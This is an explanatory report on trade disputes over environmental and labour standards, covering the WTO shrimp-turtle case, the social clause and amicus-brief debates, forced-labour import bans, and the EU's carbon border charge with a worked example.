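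The panel found for the United States in June 2001, and the Appellate Body rejected Malaysia's appeal on 22 October (Pruzin, 2001). The Appellate Body reasoned that if compliance required a signed agreement, any country in the talks could prevent the United States from complying. The guidelines were flexible enough as written, and Malaysia could not point to a refused application as evidence that they were rigid in practice. The exception remained in force while the domestic case was under appeal. But the panel had ruled that the ban would stay lawful only as long as the United States kept making serious efforts to reach an agreement.

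The talks produced a memorandum of understanding on the region's marine turtles, which took effect in September 2001. It is not legally binding, and signing it does not qualify a country for certification under Section 609. The United States and all four complainants eventually signed.

### Who may sell wild shrimp today

The State Department's current list of certified countries, in the Federal Register (2026), took effect on 21 April and includes none of the four complainants, although Thailand was certified in 1998. Twelve countries are certified for turtle programmes comparable to the American one. Ten are in Latin America and the Caribbean, and the others are Gabon and Nigeria. Sri Lanka, Oman and Hong Kong qualify because they fish only by methods that do not threaten turtles, such as small boats with hand-hauled nets. The exception for device-caught shrimp from uncertified countries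 now covers three Australian fisheries and French Guiana. Australia, which criticised the ban in both rounds of the case, has therefore benefited from the flexibility that the complainants won, but no Asian fleet of mechanised trawlers has.

India has lost nearly all its exports of wild-caught shrimp to the United States. The United States has never certified India, according to *State Department Makes No Changes to Section 609 Certifications in 2026* (2026), by the Southern Shrimp Alliance, a lobby of American shrimpers. Yet India sold 33,497 tonnes of wild-caught shrimp there in 2018–19, probably in large part through the exception for shipments caught with turtle excluder devices. American inspectors visited in 2018 and 2019. Scroll's *Indian turtle excluder device will reverse losses from ban on seafood export* says that they found boats without devices, and that the devices in use did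 not meet American specifications. The United States then stopped the imports, though it enforced the ban loosely for some years. The Southern Shrimp Alliance counts 6.7 million pounds of Indian wild shrimp entering in 2022 and only 107,000 pounds in 2025.

Down To Earth's *Odisha begins seven-month fishing ban to protect Olive Ridley turtles* (2026) gives figures from India's Marine Products Export Development Authority, the government's seafood export agency. In 2018–19 American buyers paid an average of $9.87 a kilogram, for a total of about $330 million, while other buyers paid $6.93 a kilogram. By 2023–24 India's wild-caught exports to all countries had fallen from 153,286 tonnes to 65,882, at an average of $5.26 a kilogram. The drop in tonnage is more than two and a half times what the United States had been buying, so the loss of the American market cannot directly explain all of it.

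The agency puts the loss at 4,500 crore rupees, or about $550 million. Down To Earth reports this as a total and Scroll as an annual loss. American buyers spent less than that on Indian wild shrimp in all of 2018–19, so it is plausible as an annual figure only if the embargo also reduced sales and prices elsewhere. Scroll also cites a loss of $500 million over five years, which is consistent with the agency's figure being a total.

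Some in India see the embargo as protectionist. In BusinessLine's *US restrictions continue to hit exports of wild-caught shrimps*, Charles George, a fishworkers' leader in Kerala, blamed a renewed refusal on the slowdown in the American economy. The export agency contested the inspectors' findings. But although most of India's coastal states already required the devices, Scroll reports that few boats used them, which is enough to explain the refusal.

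Since then India has done much of what the United States wanted. Its Central Institute of Fisheries Technology redesigned the turtle excluder device, and American officials approved the new version in February 2024. Onmanorama's *MPEDA eyes 100% Turtle Excluder Device adoption within a year* (2026) reports that all nine coastal states now require the device by law. Each one costs 25,000 to 28,000 rupees, and the government aims to cover the full cost. Many crews fear losing 10 to 20 per cent of their catch through the escape opening, though the export agency's trials put the loss at 1 to 5 per cent. In October 2026 the agency gave trawler owners in Odisha 1,200 free devices.

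The devices are cheap compared with the lost trade. At 25,000 rupees each, fitting all 47,000 nets that India counted in 1998 would cost about 118 crore rupees, less than 3 per cent of the loss that the export agency claims. That sum leaves out patrols, inspections and lost catch, and the number of nets may have changed a lot since 1998. But India could have paid for the devices long before 2019. Getting crews to use them was harder, and before 2019 the authorities had less reason to try.

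### Who won?

Critics in developing countries regard the 2001 ruling as decisive. India Environment Portal's *Can green mean free?* (2001) argued that the WTO's judges were making law by precedent and allowing, through litigation, environmental conditions that developing countries had opposed in negotiations. It called fears of green protectionism legitimate, but said those countries could not simply keep refusing to negotiate. The record supports much of this criticism. Section 609 survived intact, and the American government still decides alone whose programme is good enough. In principle, any large importer can now do the same, but small countries lack the buying power.

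Defenders of the outcome can point to the limits the complainants won on how the United States restricts imports. Before 1998 it could impose one programme on every exporting country at four months' notice and refuse a country without giving reasons. Afterwards it had to consider other methods, negotiate seriously with all the affected governments and treat applicants fairly. These duties bind every WTO member that relies on Article XX, including the European Union. Malaysia never applied under the new procedure, so its defeat is weak evidence of how the guidelines would have treated a good programme that differed from the American one.

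Trade evidence suggests that the complainants gained rights their own trawler fleets have hardly been able to use. The ruling changed how the United States must reach its decisions, but a fleet that does not use turtle excluder devices, and has no proven alternative, still fails certification. The Southern Shrimp Alliance says the programme proves that market access works as leverage, and India's recent efforts support the claim, since Odisha had neglected its own rule for decades. The benefit to turtles is harder to show, because nesting figures do not measure how many turtles drown in nets. Down To Earth reports that about 607,000 turtles nested at Odisha's Gahirmatha sanctuary in March 2025 and that no mass nesting took place in 2026, an absence that a forest officer called natural.

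The burden has also fallen unevenly within India. Jacob and Mukherjee (2026), in *US shrimp trade dispute*, put India's seafood sales to the United States at $2.33 billion in 2025–26, more than nine-tenths of it frozen shrimp. Nearly all of that shrimp must have been farmed, because the United States now imports hardly any wild shrimp from India. Section 609 therefore hurts trawler crews and the processors who buy from them, but not India's main shrimp business, which is farming. The Southern Shrimp Alliance is now challenging that business on other grounds, and has asked the United States International Trade Commission to block imports from Nekkanti Sea Foods, a large Indian exporter, over alleged forced labour. The Indian exporters' association says "pure business interests" lie behind the complaint.

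## Why did developing countries oppose outside briefs and labour clauses at the WTO?

The shrimp complainants also lost a procedural point in 1998, when the Appellate Body held that panels may consider submissions they have not requested, known as amicus curiae ("friend of the court") briefs. These may come from campaign groups, trade associations, unions or professors. In the shrimp case they came from conservation groups that supported the American ban.

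Officials from many developing countries saw outside briefs as one more way for well-funded groups in rich countries to gain power over poorer exporters. They had already spent four years resisting another, the social clause, a proposed trade rule that would allow sanctions against countries that breach core labour standards. Those standards protect the freedom to form unions and bargain collectively, and prohibit forced labour, child labour and discrimination at work.

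### The social clause, from Marrakesh to Seattle

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions all vote, writes international conventions on labour standards. It can investigate and criticise a government but has little power to punish one. The WTO can authorise trade retaliation, so unions in rich countries wanted it to cover labour standards too. The United States and France raised the issue at Marrakesh in April 1994, when ministers signed the agreements that created the WTO, but developing countries kept it out of the agreed texts. In January 1995 their labour ministers met in Delhi and rejected any link between trade and labour standards. Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, said that western governments wanted to remove East Asia's competitive edge.

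The dispute peaked at the WTO's first ministerial conference, in Singapore in December 1996. A month earlier, SUNS (1996) had reported that the draft declaration by Renato Ruggiero, the WTO's Director-General, in effect adopted the American position on labour. The organisers withdrew an invitation for the head of the ILO to speak after developing countries objected.

Rich countries disagreed about how the WTO should handle labour standards. IISD recorded that the United States asked the WTO to do more to acknowledge the link between trade and labour standards, and that Norway and Austria supported WTO work on it. Denmark did too, but it opposed sanctions and did not want to erode the advantage of low-wage countries. Germany agreed with Venezuela that freer trade brings prosperity, which makes labour standards easier to meet.

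In paragraph 4 of the Singapore Declaration (WTO 1996), ministers renewed their commitment to core labour standards and named the ILO as the competent body to set and deal with them. They rejected the use of labour standards for protectionist purposes and agreed that the comparative advantage of countries, particularly low-wage developing ones, "must in no way be put into question". They also noted that the WTO and ILO secretariats would continue to collaborate.

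Developing countries disagreed about whether to accept any text on labour. According to Global Policy Forum, a group that monitors the United Nations, some feared that a paragraph would give supporters of a social clause an opening, while others thought it would settle the question for good. Supporters did see an opening. *WTO’s Small Step Forward on Workers’ Rights*, in the Los Angeles Times, described the paragraph as a step towards enforceable rules, and said supporters had secured it only by promising not to harm developing countries' interests.

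The conference chairman, Singapore's trade minister Yeo Cheow Tong, said in his final statement that the paragraph did not put labour on the WTO's agenda and authorised no new work (SUNS, 1996). Martin Khor, a Malaysian campaigner, wrote in *After Singapore, the battle of interpretations begin* that the two sides were already contradicting each other at their press conferences. Yeo's reading has prevailed inside the WTO, but unions have found a modest use for the paragraph elsewhere. The ITUC, the international union confederation, cites it as the basis for its reports on countries whose trade policies the WTO is reviewing.

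The United States went to the Seattle conference in late 1999 asking only for a WTO working group on trade and labour. During the conference, President Bill Clinton told the *Seattle Post-Intelligencer* that countries should eventually face sanctions for breaking labour provisions. His negotiators played the remark down, but it confirmed opponents' claim that the working group was the first step towards penalties. Vice-President Al Gore was also seeking the unions' support for the 2000 presidential election, which made the proposal look like domestic politics. Egypt's trade minister, Youssef Boutros-Ghali, asked why industrial countries had begun to worry about Third World workers just when those workers had become competitive.

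The conference collapsed without a declaration. Clinton's remark hardened the opposition, but it was not the only cause of the failure. Governments were also deadlocked over farm subsidies, and African, Caribbean and Latin American delegations protested that the main negotiators had shut them out of the small meetings where the bargaining took place. Ministers at Doha in November 2001 reaffirmed the Singapore paragraph and took note of the ILO's work, according to the Organization of American States.

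### Would a social clause have cost workers their jobs?

Governments that opposed a labour clause argued that cheap labour was the main thing their countries had to sell. They called the campaign for the clause "little more than a smokescreen for protectionism", according to a WTO summary of the debate. The unions replied that the clause did not concern wages. According to ILO training material, they argued that core standards would prevent extreme exploitation and cut-throat competition without ending developing countries' advantage, and that conditions would improve gradually as trade grew.

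A hypothetical example shows what is right in each argument. Suppose an hour of sewing costs $1 in Suran and $12 in Norland, and Suran's seamstresses form a union and win a 20 per cent rise. Their hour now costs $1.20, still a tenth of the Norland price, so Norland's factories win back no work. But a foreign buyer may move to a neighbouring poor country that jails union organisers and still offers the same work at $1. This supports the unions' argument for a floor that applies to every country at once, and explains why one government might hesitate to act alone. If the clause were later extended to wages, however, it would threaten Suran's advantage over Norland, and the talk of enforceable rules gave Suran's officials reason to expect more demands.

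In 1996 the OECD, the rich countries' research organisation, reported that countries with weak core labour standards did not export more successfully overall than countries with strong ones. If so, part of the arguments both for and against labour clauses was weaker than it seemed, since respecting the standards would cost poor countries less than their governments feared, and breaches explained little of the job losses in rich countries.

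Opponents also argued that sanctions would hurt the workers they were meant to help, and events in Bangladesh supported this argument. In 1992 Senator Tom Harkin proposed a ban on American imports made by children. Congress never passed the bill, but the threat led Bangladesh's garment factories to dismiss tens of thousands of children. UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, reported in 1997 that many had moved to worse work, such as crushing stones or prostitution. It also estimated that fewer than 5 per cent of the world's child workers were in export industries, so a trade sanction would not reach most of them.

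The Bangladeshi case is good evidence against sudden threats with no provision for the people affected. In 1995 the garment exporters agreed with UNICEF and the ILO to move the remaining children into schools and pay them a stipend. But the case is weaker evidence about the other core labour standards, because an employer can comply with a ban on child labour by dismissing the children, whereas dismissing workers for joining a union is itself a breach. The international union federation of the time proposed an ILO inquiry, technical help and a period for improvement before any trade penalty.

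Unions in developing countries were divided over a social clause. Most of India's national federations sided with their government in opposing it, while COSATU, South Africa's largest federation, supported one. Unions restricted by their own governments had more reason to want pressure from abroad. Malaysia, for example, did not let workers in electronics, its largest export industry, form a national union. The Malaysian government's opposition to a social clause therefore protected this restriction as well as the country's wage advantage, and the interests it defended in Geneva were not identical to those of its workers.

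### Who may write to the judges?

The argument about outside briefs was over the word "seek" in Article 13 of the WTO's rules on disputes, which says a panel may seek information from any source. The panel in the shrimp case inferred that it could not accept information it had not sought. *Membership and Its Priveleges*, a draft paper by the American-based trade lawyer Robert Howse, explains why the Appellate Body reversed this. It read the article together with panels' power to set their own procedures and their duty to assess each case objectively, and concluded that panels could accept unsolicited material if it helped them. The ruling left that choice to the panel and gave outside groups no right to be heard.

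The ruling applied to panels, but in May 2000, in a dispute over American duties on British steel, the Appellate Body claimed the same discretion for itself. Raghavan (2000), in *Appellate Body Asserts Right to Receive Amicus Curiae Briefs*, noted that it did this despite harsh criticism from most members in 1998. The judges reasoned that nothing in the rules forbade it and that they could draw up their own procedures. Third World Network reported that when members adopted the steel ruling in June, every government that spoke on the matter except the United States objected.

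Outside briefs became a more important issue when Canada appealed in October 2000 over France's ban on asbestos, because the case attracted far more outside interest than a dispute over steel. By 8 November, the Appellate Body had received thirteen unsolicited briefs. Nearly all came from asbestos producers and their associations, and more than half came from developing countries, including Colombia, El Salvador, Senegal, Sri Lanka and Thailand. Industries in poor countries were evidently as willing as campaigners in rich countries to submit briefs.

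The judges returned these briefs and announced a procedure for this case only. Applicants had eight days to request permission to submit a brief, in no more than three pages. *Appellate Body sets rules for NGO briefs in asbestos case* (Raghavan, 2000) lists what they had to disclose, including their membership, aims, sources of finance and any relationship with a government in the dispute. They also had to show that they would add something the governments had not already argued. These conditions addressed a reasonable worry that a government could use a group it funded to make arguments it preferred not to make itself. But the WTO secretariat then sent the notice to hundreds of non-governmental organisations (NGOs), several of which took it as an invitation.

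All seventeen applications failed, including those from Greenpeace, the Worldwide Fund for Nature and Howse. Laurie Kazan-Allen, an anti-asbestos campaigner whose own organisation was refused, describes in *The WTO* what happened to the seven she traced. Two arrived after the deadline, one of them a joint application from two international union federations that was half an hour late. The other five applicants received a standard letter saying that they had not complied sufficiently with the requirements, and got no answer when they asked for clarification.

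It is hard to tell whether the judges gave way to political pressure. *Status of non-governmental entities and dispute settlement mechanism of the WTO* (Hussain, 2003), a McGill University law thesis, places the refusals after the members' protest meeting of 22 November. But *General Council meet on Appellate Body and NGO amicus petitions* (Raghavan, 2000) had already reported diplomats saying that no applicant had received permission. Even if the refusals came before the meeting, the judges knew members were angry, because India and Mexico had criticised the procedure on 9 November and Egypt had called for the meeting soon afterwards. Howse thinks the Appellate Body should have accepted at least one brief to protect its reputation for independence.

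### The meeting of 22 November 2000

Egypt's ambassador, Fayza Aboulnaga, requested the special session of the General Council, the WTO's governing body between ministerial conferences, on behalf of the informal group of developing countries. She also told members that they should keep their post-Seattle promise to give smaller delegations a fuller part in decisions before opening the WTO to outsiders. Raghavan quotes her as calling it ironic that members were discussing access for NGOs while requests from intergovernmental organisations for observer status remained blocked.

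Capdevila's *Civil Society Groups Spark Power Battle within WTO* (2000) reports that every speaker except the American criticised the judges. India's ambassador, Srinivasan Narayanan, called the Appellate Body "the most powerful institution in the world". Business Line's *India protests WTO body's decision* (2000) adds that India considered the question substantive and held that the judges had no authority to settle it by calling it procedural. Uruguay's Carlos Pérez del Castillo saw a change in the balance between the WTO's institutions. According to Kazan-Allen, Pakistan's representative called for the Appellate Body's chairman to resign. Five days earlier, Canada had said that the whole membership should decide the question, although the procedure concerned Canada's own appeal.

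The governments' strongest objection concerned the rights reserved for WTO members. To be heard in a dispute, a government must notify its interest at the panel stage. If it realises only later that a ruling affects it, it has no right to take part in the appeal, whereas an NGO in the same position could now apply to submit a brief. India and Hong Kong had complained of this in earlier cases. Howse answers that members have a right to a hearing, while judges can choose whether to read outsiders' briefs. This is correct in law, but a government that had missed the deadline had neither the right to a hearing nor the chance to have a brief considered.

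Developing countries also had a more practical concern about resources. An appeal lasts 60 to 90 days, and in that time a small trade ministry would have to answer outside groups as well as its opponent. One developing-country negotiator told Capdevila that only NGOs able to maintain an office in Geneva could get access, and that almost all of these came from the industrialised North. Hussain reports that India also argued that a government agrees its position with its own citizens before a case begins, so a second chance to influence the judges would weaken the governments that must carry out the ruling.

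The evidence supports the concern about workload better than the claim that outside briefs always serve the North. Groups from Chile, Sri Lanka and the Philippines had joined an American organisation in one of the shrimp briefs, though it is unclear from this who paid for the brief or led the work. Howse argues that companies in rich countries hardly need briefs, because their lobbyists and lawyers already talk to delegates privately. He thinks that Geneva's trade officials, from rich and poor countries alike, wanted to keep NGOs out, and that those from rich countries found it convenient to let developing countries lead the attack. The near-unanimity in November 2000 fits that view, although Howse had a stake in the matter because his own brief had been rejected.

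The last objection was that the tribunal was making rules. Because a WTO ruling stands unless every member rejects it, governments can hardly ever correct the judges. India and its allies maintained that negotiators had considered and rejected outside briefs during the Uruguay Round, the talks that created the WTO. If so, the judges had given themselves a power that the drafters had withheld. Hussain defends the judges by arguing that the Appellate Body needs outside information because it cannot send a case back to the panel when the facts are incomplete. This is a weak defence, because appeals are limited to questions of law.

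The meeting's chairman, Kåre Bryn of Norway, told the Appellate Body that members wanted it to exercise "extreme caution". His message did not bind the judges, and members could not reach a consensus on anything stronger because the United States was opposed. They could in theory have voted on an authoritative interpretation, as Raghavan urged, but the WTO avoids votes.

### What happened to the briefs

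The Appellate Body has not repeated the asbestos procedure, but it has kept its power to accept outside briefs. In Malaysia's second shrimp case in 2001, Howse sent another brief, and the judges found it unnecessary to consider it. A year later, in Peru's dispute with the European Communities over which fish may be sold as sardines, Morocco submitted a brief although it had not joined as a third party. Peru objected. The judges ruled that a WTO member could also write as a friend of the court, which answered the complaint that outsiders had greater rights than governments, but they found that the brief did not help them decide the case.

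WTO members tried to settle the question of outside briefs by negotiation. The European Communities had opposed briefs in the steel case, but by 2002 they were proposing formal rules for them. In February 2003 India, on behalf of Cuba, the Dominican Republic, Egypt, Honduras, Jamaica and Malaysia, proposed a footnote barring panels from accepting unsolicited information. Jordan was willing to allow briefs but wanted clear limits, because it worried about the cost to poor countries of answering them. Members missed their May 2003 deadline without agreeing, so judges can still accept outside briefs. Because judges have been cautious with them since 2000, however, the briefs have had little visible influence on rulings.

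### Are labour and environment the same case?

Venezuela had linked environmental and labour measures in the tuna dispute, when it asked what would stop a country from refusing goods from places with low wages. In both cases the importer judges how a good was made, and a ban hurts the exporter. But the WTO's founders treated them differently. They named sustainable development in the preamble to its founding agreement, which Deere Birkbeck attributes to a deliberate effort by a few supporters. They also set up a Committee on Trade and Environment that could recommend changes to trade rules (Gentile 2009, *International Trade and the Environment*), but labour has no such committee. Article XX contains exceptions for animal life and natural resources, but its only explicit exception on labour covers the products of prisons.

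The harm differs too. American officials could argue that sea turtles swim in American waters, but a locked factory door in Dhaka endangers only the people inside, so in this respect a labour sanction is a clearer case of one country overruling another. However, every ILO member has accepted a duty to respect the core principles, whereas few exporting countries had accepted the American rule on shrimp nets before the embargo. A government that jails union organisers therefore cannot easily claim that foreigners invented the standard it is breaking. The defensible objection, which paragraph 4 records, is to using trade sanctions to enforce the principles.

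### Labour conditions outside the WTO

Supporters of a social clause pursued it outside the WTO. The United States, Canada and Mexico had attached a side agreement on labour to NAFTA in 1994, and in 2000 the United States put labour obligations into the main text of its trade agreement with Jordan. The United States also offered a reward in a 1999 textile agreement, which let Cambodia sell more clothing in the American market if working conditions in its factories improved. ILO inspectors checked the factories. Cambodia's garment exports and employment grew in the following years, a better result than the threat had produced in Bangladesh, although quotas on Cambodia's rivals also helped.

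Enforcing labour obligations between governments proved difficult. The United States brought a case against Guatemala under a Central American agreement and lost in 2017, because the panel found it had not proved that Guatemala's failures to enforce its labour law affected trade. Negotiators of the agreement that replaced NAFTA in 2020 therefore made labour cases easier to win and added a mechanism that targets single factories. After an American complaint in 2021 about a General Motors plant in Silao, Mexico, workers there got a fair vote, a new independent union and a pay rise. The mechanism reaches Mexican factories much more easily than American ones, which is the one-sidedness developing countries had feared, though the workers in Silao gained from it.

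India still objects more to enforcing labour standards through trade agreements than to the standards themselves. Its 2025 trade agreement with the United Kingdom has a labour chapter, but neither government can take a breach of it to dispute settlement.

Import bans on goods made with forced labour go further, because the importing country can act without any agreement. The American ban dates from the Tariff Act of 1930. It originally exempted goods that American producers could not supply in sufficient quantity, so it applied mainly where a domestic competitor stood to gain, which is unusually direct evidence of protectionist design. Congress repealed the exemption in 2016, and enforcement then grew quickly. In July 2020 American customs stopped gloves from Top Glove, a Malaysian company that was the world's largest maker. The company repaid its migrant workers about 136 million ringgit,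 roughly $33 million, in recruitment fees, and customs lifted the ban in September 2021. That ban is hard to explain as protectionism, because gloves were in short supply during the pandemic and few American firms made them. Protectionism is a more plausible motive for the Southern Shrimp Alliance's complaint against an Indian exporter, because the complainants sell the competing product.

Under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, in force since June 2022, American customs officers presume that anything made wholly or partly in China's Xinjiang region involves forced labour, and the importer must prove otherwise. This has held up large shipments from factories in Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam that use Chinese materials, so other Asian exporters bear part of the cost of a policy aimed at China. In 2024 the European Union adopted its own ban on goods made with forced labour, which applies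 from December 2027. It covers goods made inside the Union as well as imports, and the authorities must prove the forced labour. This makes it harder to call the ban disguised protection, though a small supplier may still struggle to document its materials.

The United States has also begun to ask other governments to ban imports made with forced labour. Malaysia agreed to do so in a trade deal it signed in October 2025, when it was trying to limit new American tariffs. In March 2026 the United States Trade Representative opened investigations into sixty economies, including the European Union, Japan and India, for failing to adopt or enforce such a ban. The law he used allows him to impose tariffs in response.

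## What have the Rio and climate treaty clauses on unilateral trade measures achieved?

In 1992 developing countries won two international texts against trade measures that an importer adopts without the consent of the countries affected. One is Principle 12 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro that June. The other is Article 3.5 of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, a treaty opened for signature at the summit. India, China and others now invoke Article 3.5 against the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), the EU's charge on the emissions embodied in certain imports.

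### What the clauses say

Under Principle 12, states should cooperate on an open economic system that brings growth to all countries. Environmental trade measures should not be a means of "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination" or "a disguised restriction on international trade", wording borrowed from the chapeau of the GATT's Article XX. The third sentence goes further: unilateral actions on environmental problems "outside the jurisdiction of the importing country should be avoided". Finally, measures on cross-border or global problems "should, as far as possible, be based on an international consensus".

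Negotiators settled this wording in New York in the spring of 1992, about six months after the first tuna panel sided with Mexico. The third sentence states the panel's main objection in general terms. The United States accepted the text but recorded at Rio its interpretation that trade measures could sometimes be an effective and appropriate response to environmental concerns, including concerns outside national jurisdiction.

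The wording leaves importing countries a good deal of room to act. It uses the advisory "should" rather than the binding "shall", and a government can try to avoid something and still end up doing it. The third sentence fits climate change poorly because carbon dioxide from an Indian steelworks also warms Europe. A carbon charge therefore falls mainly under the last sentence, and an importing country that has negotiated for years without success can say it went as far as possible.

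Article 3.5 of the climate convention repeats the appeal for an open economic system, with a particular mention of developing countries, but has no counterpart to the sentence about jurisdiction. It says that measures to combat climate change, "including unilateral ones", should not amount to arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. A column in the Indian newspaper Financial Express describes the article as rejecting unilateral climate measures that restrict trade. This is an overstatement, because subjecting unilateral measures to a test implies that some of them will pass. The article also omits the chapeau's phrase about countries "where the same conditions prevail", and no tribunal has had to decide whether the omission matters.

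The United States had not wanted the convention to include an article on principles. When developing countries insisted, American negotiators obtained changes that weakened it. They added an opening line under which the principles "guide" the parties in carrying out the treaty. They replaced "States" with "Parties", which makes it harder to argue that the principles bind governments in general. They also added the words "inter alia" to signal that parties may follow principles that the article does not list.

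### What legal force they have

The Rio Declaration is not a treaty. Article 3.5 of the climate convention is part of a treaty but is worded as advice. A government that believes another has broken Article 3.5 can take the case to court only if both have accepted the court's jurisdiction. WTO panels can enforce only WTO agreements, though they may use other texts to interpret them.

Principle 12 had its clearest legal effect in the 1998 shrimp ruling, where the Appellate Body cited it, among other texts, as evidence that governments prefer negotiated solutions to cross-border environmental problems. This supported its finding that the United States had not negotiated seriously. In Malaysia's second case, the judges read the principle's words "as far as possible" to mean that an agreement was preferred but not required.

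Article 3.5 adds little to this in law, because exporters could already rely on the same test in the GATT. Its value to developing countries is political, because it entitles them to raise trade measures in the climate talks. Article 3.1 of the same convention recognises common but differentiated responsibilities and asks developed countries to take the lead. Down To Earth's *COP30* argues that rich countries prefer to discuss trade elsewhere because equity and historical responsibility are not part of the discussion there. Rich countries say that the WTO already deals with trade measures.

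Governments made little use of the article for almost thirty years. *Trade's emergence at international climate talks and the limits on consensus*, from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, attributes the change to the growth of clean-energy markets and to national climate policies that now reach heavy industry. Both raised fears about competitiveness, and governments responded with policies that mix climate and trade aims, most prominently CBAM.

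### How CBAM works

Since 2005 the EU's emissions trading system has required steelworks, cement kilns and power stations to surrender one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Factories with foreign competitors have received many of their allowances free, because the EU feared carbon leakage, in which production and its emissions move to countries with no carbon price. But free allowances weaken the incentive to invest in cleaner plants. In 2023 the EU adopted a law that gradually withdraws them and charges importers a matching carbon price.

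Infobae's *La COP31 deja pendientes definiciones clave para el comercio internacional* (2026) lists the goods covered as aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen, and iron and steel. The law also covers electricity. Importers only had to report emissions from October 2023, and the charge applies to goods that enter from 1 January 2026. An importer arrives at the bill in five steps:

1. Find the embedded emissions, meaning the greenhouse gases released in making each tonne of the good and certain of its inputs. For steel these exclude emissions from the electricity used. The importer needs verified figures from the factory, or else must use the European Commission's default values, which include a mark-up.
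2. Subtract an amount that reflects the free allowances European producers still receive. This is an official benchmark for the product, multiplied by a percentage that falls each year.
3. Multiply the remainder by the price of a CBAM certificate, which follows the auction price of European allowances.
4. Deduct any carbon price already paid in the country of production, net of rebates.
5. Buy certificates for the balance and surrender them. Sales for 2026 imports open in February 2027.

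If E is the embedded emissions per tonne of product, B the benchmark, f the percentage still in force, P the certificate price and A the carbon price paid abroad on that tonne, then

charge per tonne = P × (E − f × B) − A

and the charge cannot fall below zero. (The full rules also contain a correction factor for years when free allowances exceed their overall cap.)

Suppose that Suran, the poor country with the tanneries, also has a steel mill that emits 2.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel. For illustration, assume a benchmark of 1.4 tonnes and a certificate price of €80, which are round numbers and not official values. In 2026 f is 97.5 per cent, so the importer subtracts 1.365 tonnes from 2.2 and pays about €67 for the remaining 0.835. The table follows the 2023 law's timetable and holds the other numbers constant. Its last column shows a cleaner mill whose emissions equal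 the benchmark.

| Year | Share of benchmark deducted | Charge on Suran's steel | Charge on steel at the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 97.5% | €67 | €3 |
| 2028 | 90% | €75 | €11 |
| 2030 | 51.5% | €118 | €54 |
| 2032 | 26.5% | €146 | €82 |
| 2034 | 0% | €176 | €112 |

Suran's mill faces more than a third of its final charge in the first year, because the deduction never covers the 0.8 tonnes by which it exceeds the benchmark. That excess costs €64 in every row. The common description of the charge as starting at 2.5 per cent and rising to the full amount is roughly true only of a mill at the benchmark. Since poorer countries often have older or coal-fired mills, the gradual phase-in helps them less than it appears to.

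A European mill with the same emissions would also have to buy allowances for 0.835 tonnes, at about €80 each. European producers pay the same as importers, and a clean foreign mill pays less than a dirty European one, which is the EU's best evidence that the charge is not disguised protection.

The fourth step was designed with foreign governments in mind. If Suran collects a carbon tax of €15 on that tonne of steel, the EU's charge falls from €67 to €52. The steel costs its buyer the same overall, but Suran's treasury gets the €15, so Suran has a reason to tax its own exporters before the EU does. In *CBAM turns inward* (October 2026), written for the European development policy institute ECDPM, Moreschi and Medinilla credit the prospect of this deduction with encouraging carbon pricing in Türkiye, Brazil and China. According to the Financial Express column, CBAM has also hastened the growth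 of India's carbon credit market.

### The objections and the EU's replies

Brazil, South Africa, India and China, which negotiate together on climate as the BASIC group, jointly objected in April 2021, before the Commission published its proposal. They called a carbon charge at the border discriminatory and contrary to common but differentiated responsibilities. They argue that richer countries caused most of the warming so far and agreed to move first, but CBAM charges an Indian steelmaker the same price per tonne of carbon dioxide as a German one. India emits well under half as much carbon dioxide per person as the EU.

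The EU answers that differentiated duties concern each state's commitments on its own emissions, and that CBAM sets no target for any country, including India, but charges for goods sold in Europe, whichever country they come from. The EU also argues that exempting poor countries would invite companies to route high-emission steel through them. These replies reasonably defend the charge's purpose but do not address the complaint about its cost. The 2023 law does not exempt even the least developed countries, and estimated losses vary greatly among exporting countries.

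The leakage argument is harder to judge. Economists mostly found little leakage in the trading system's earlier years. Critics conclude that the EU is solving a problem that hardly exists. The EU can reply that free allowances, which are now being phased out, prevented leakage. Both readings fit the evidence, because European heavy industry has not yet faced a high carbon price without either free allowances or a border charge.

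Exporting governments also object to the EU keeping the revenue from its carbon border charge. The Commission has proposed that three-quarters of it go to the EU budget and the rest to the member states that collect it. If the aim were only to cut emissions, the EU could return the money to the countries whose factories have to change. The EU says that it gives climate aid separately and that exporting countries can keep the revenue by taxing carbon themselves. China and South Africa already price carbon, but China gives its factories most of their allowances free and South Africa allows large deductions from its carbon tax, so importers can subtract little from the EU charge.

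Another difficulty arises when governments cut emissions by means other than a carbon price. The EU deducts an explicit carbon price from its border charge, but not the cost of obeying a regulation such as a compulsory efficiency standard. India could argue from the shrimp ruling that an importing country may not insist on its own method if another works as well. The EU has a good reply, since a factory that becomes cleaner under any policy has lower embedded emissions and so a smaller bill. But a factory that spent a great deal for a modest reduction gets credit only for the reduction.

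For exporters in African and least developed countries, verification may cost more than the charge. A small foundry needs meters, records and an accredited verifier, and many African countries have few or no accredited verifiers. In 2025 the EU exempted importers that bring in less than 50 tonnes of covered goods a year, except for electricity and hydrogen. This helps small European buyers, but a small African foundry that sells to a large European importer still has to produce the data or accept the default values.

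The EU is now revising the law, and the revision gives critics better evidence than the original text did. Moreschi and Medinilla report that the Commission wants to extend CBAM to more finished products, count emissions in aluminium and steel scrap from factories, and set up a Temporary Decarbonisation Fund. They describe these changes as part of a wider push to protect European industry. The Commission also offered to let importers use carbon credits created under the Paris Agreement, which would have helped developing countries that sell them. The member states and the European Parliament both rejected that offer, and they have yet to agree on a final text.

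### The fight for a place on the agenda

The parties to the climate convention meet each year as the Conference of the Parties (COP). Starting at COP28 in Dubai in 2023, the BASIC countries asked for a separate agenda item on unilateral trade measures. C2ES, an American climate policy institute, explains in *Climate and Trade Dialogue* (2026) that many parties considered trade a matter for the trade system, and that adding an item needs consensus. Governments in Dubai instead repeated the language of Article 3.5 in their general decision. A similar request delayed the opening of COP29 in Baku in 2024 and also failed.

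Negotiators then took up the subject indirectly, under other topics. At Baku, according to C2ES's *Considerations For the First Climate and Trade Dialogue Discussion Paper*, a committee on the economic effects of climate policy got a work plan that mentioned "cross-border impacts" for the first time. At the Bonn talks in June 2025, Bolivia proposed an agenda item on behalf of the Like-Minded Developing Countries, a group that includes India, China and Saudi Arabia. The dispute delayed the start of work, and the parties agreed to discuss trade under a programme on just transition, which deals with workers and communities affected by the shift to clean energy.

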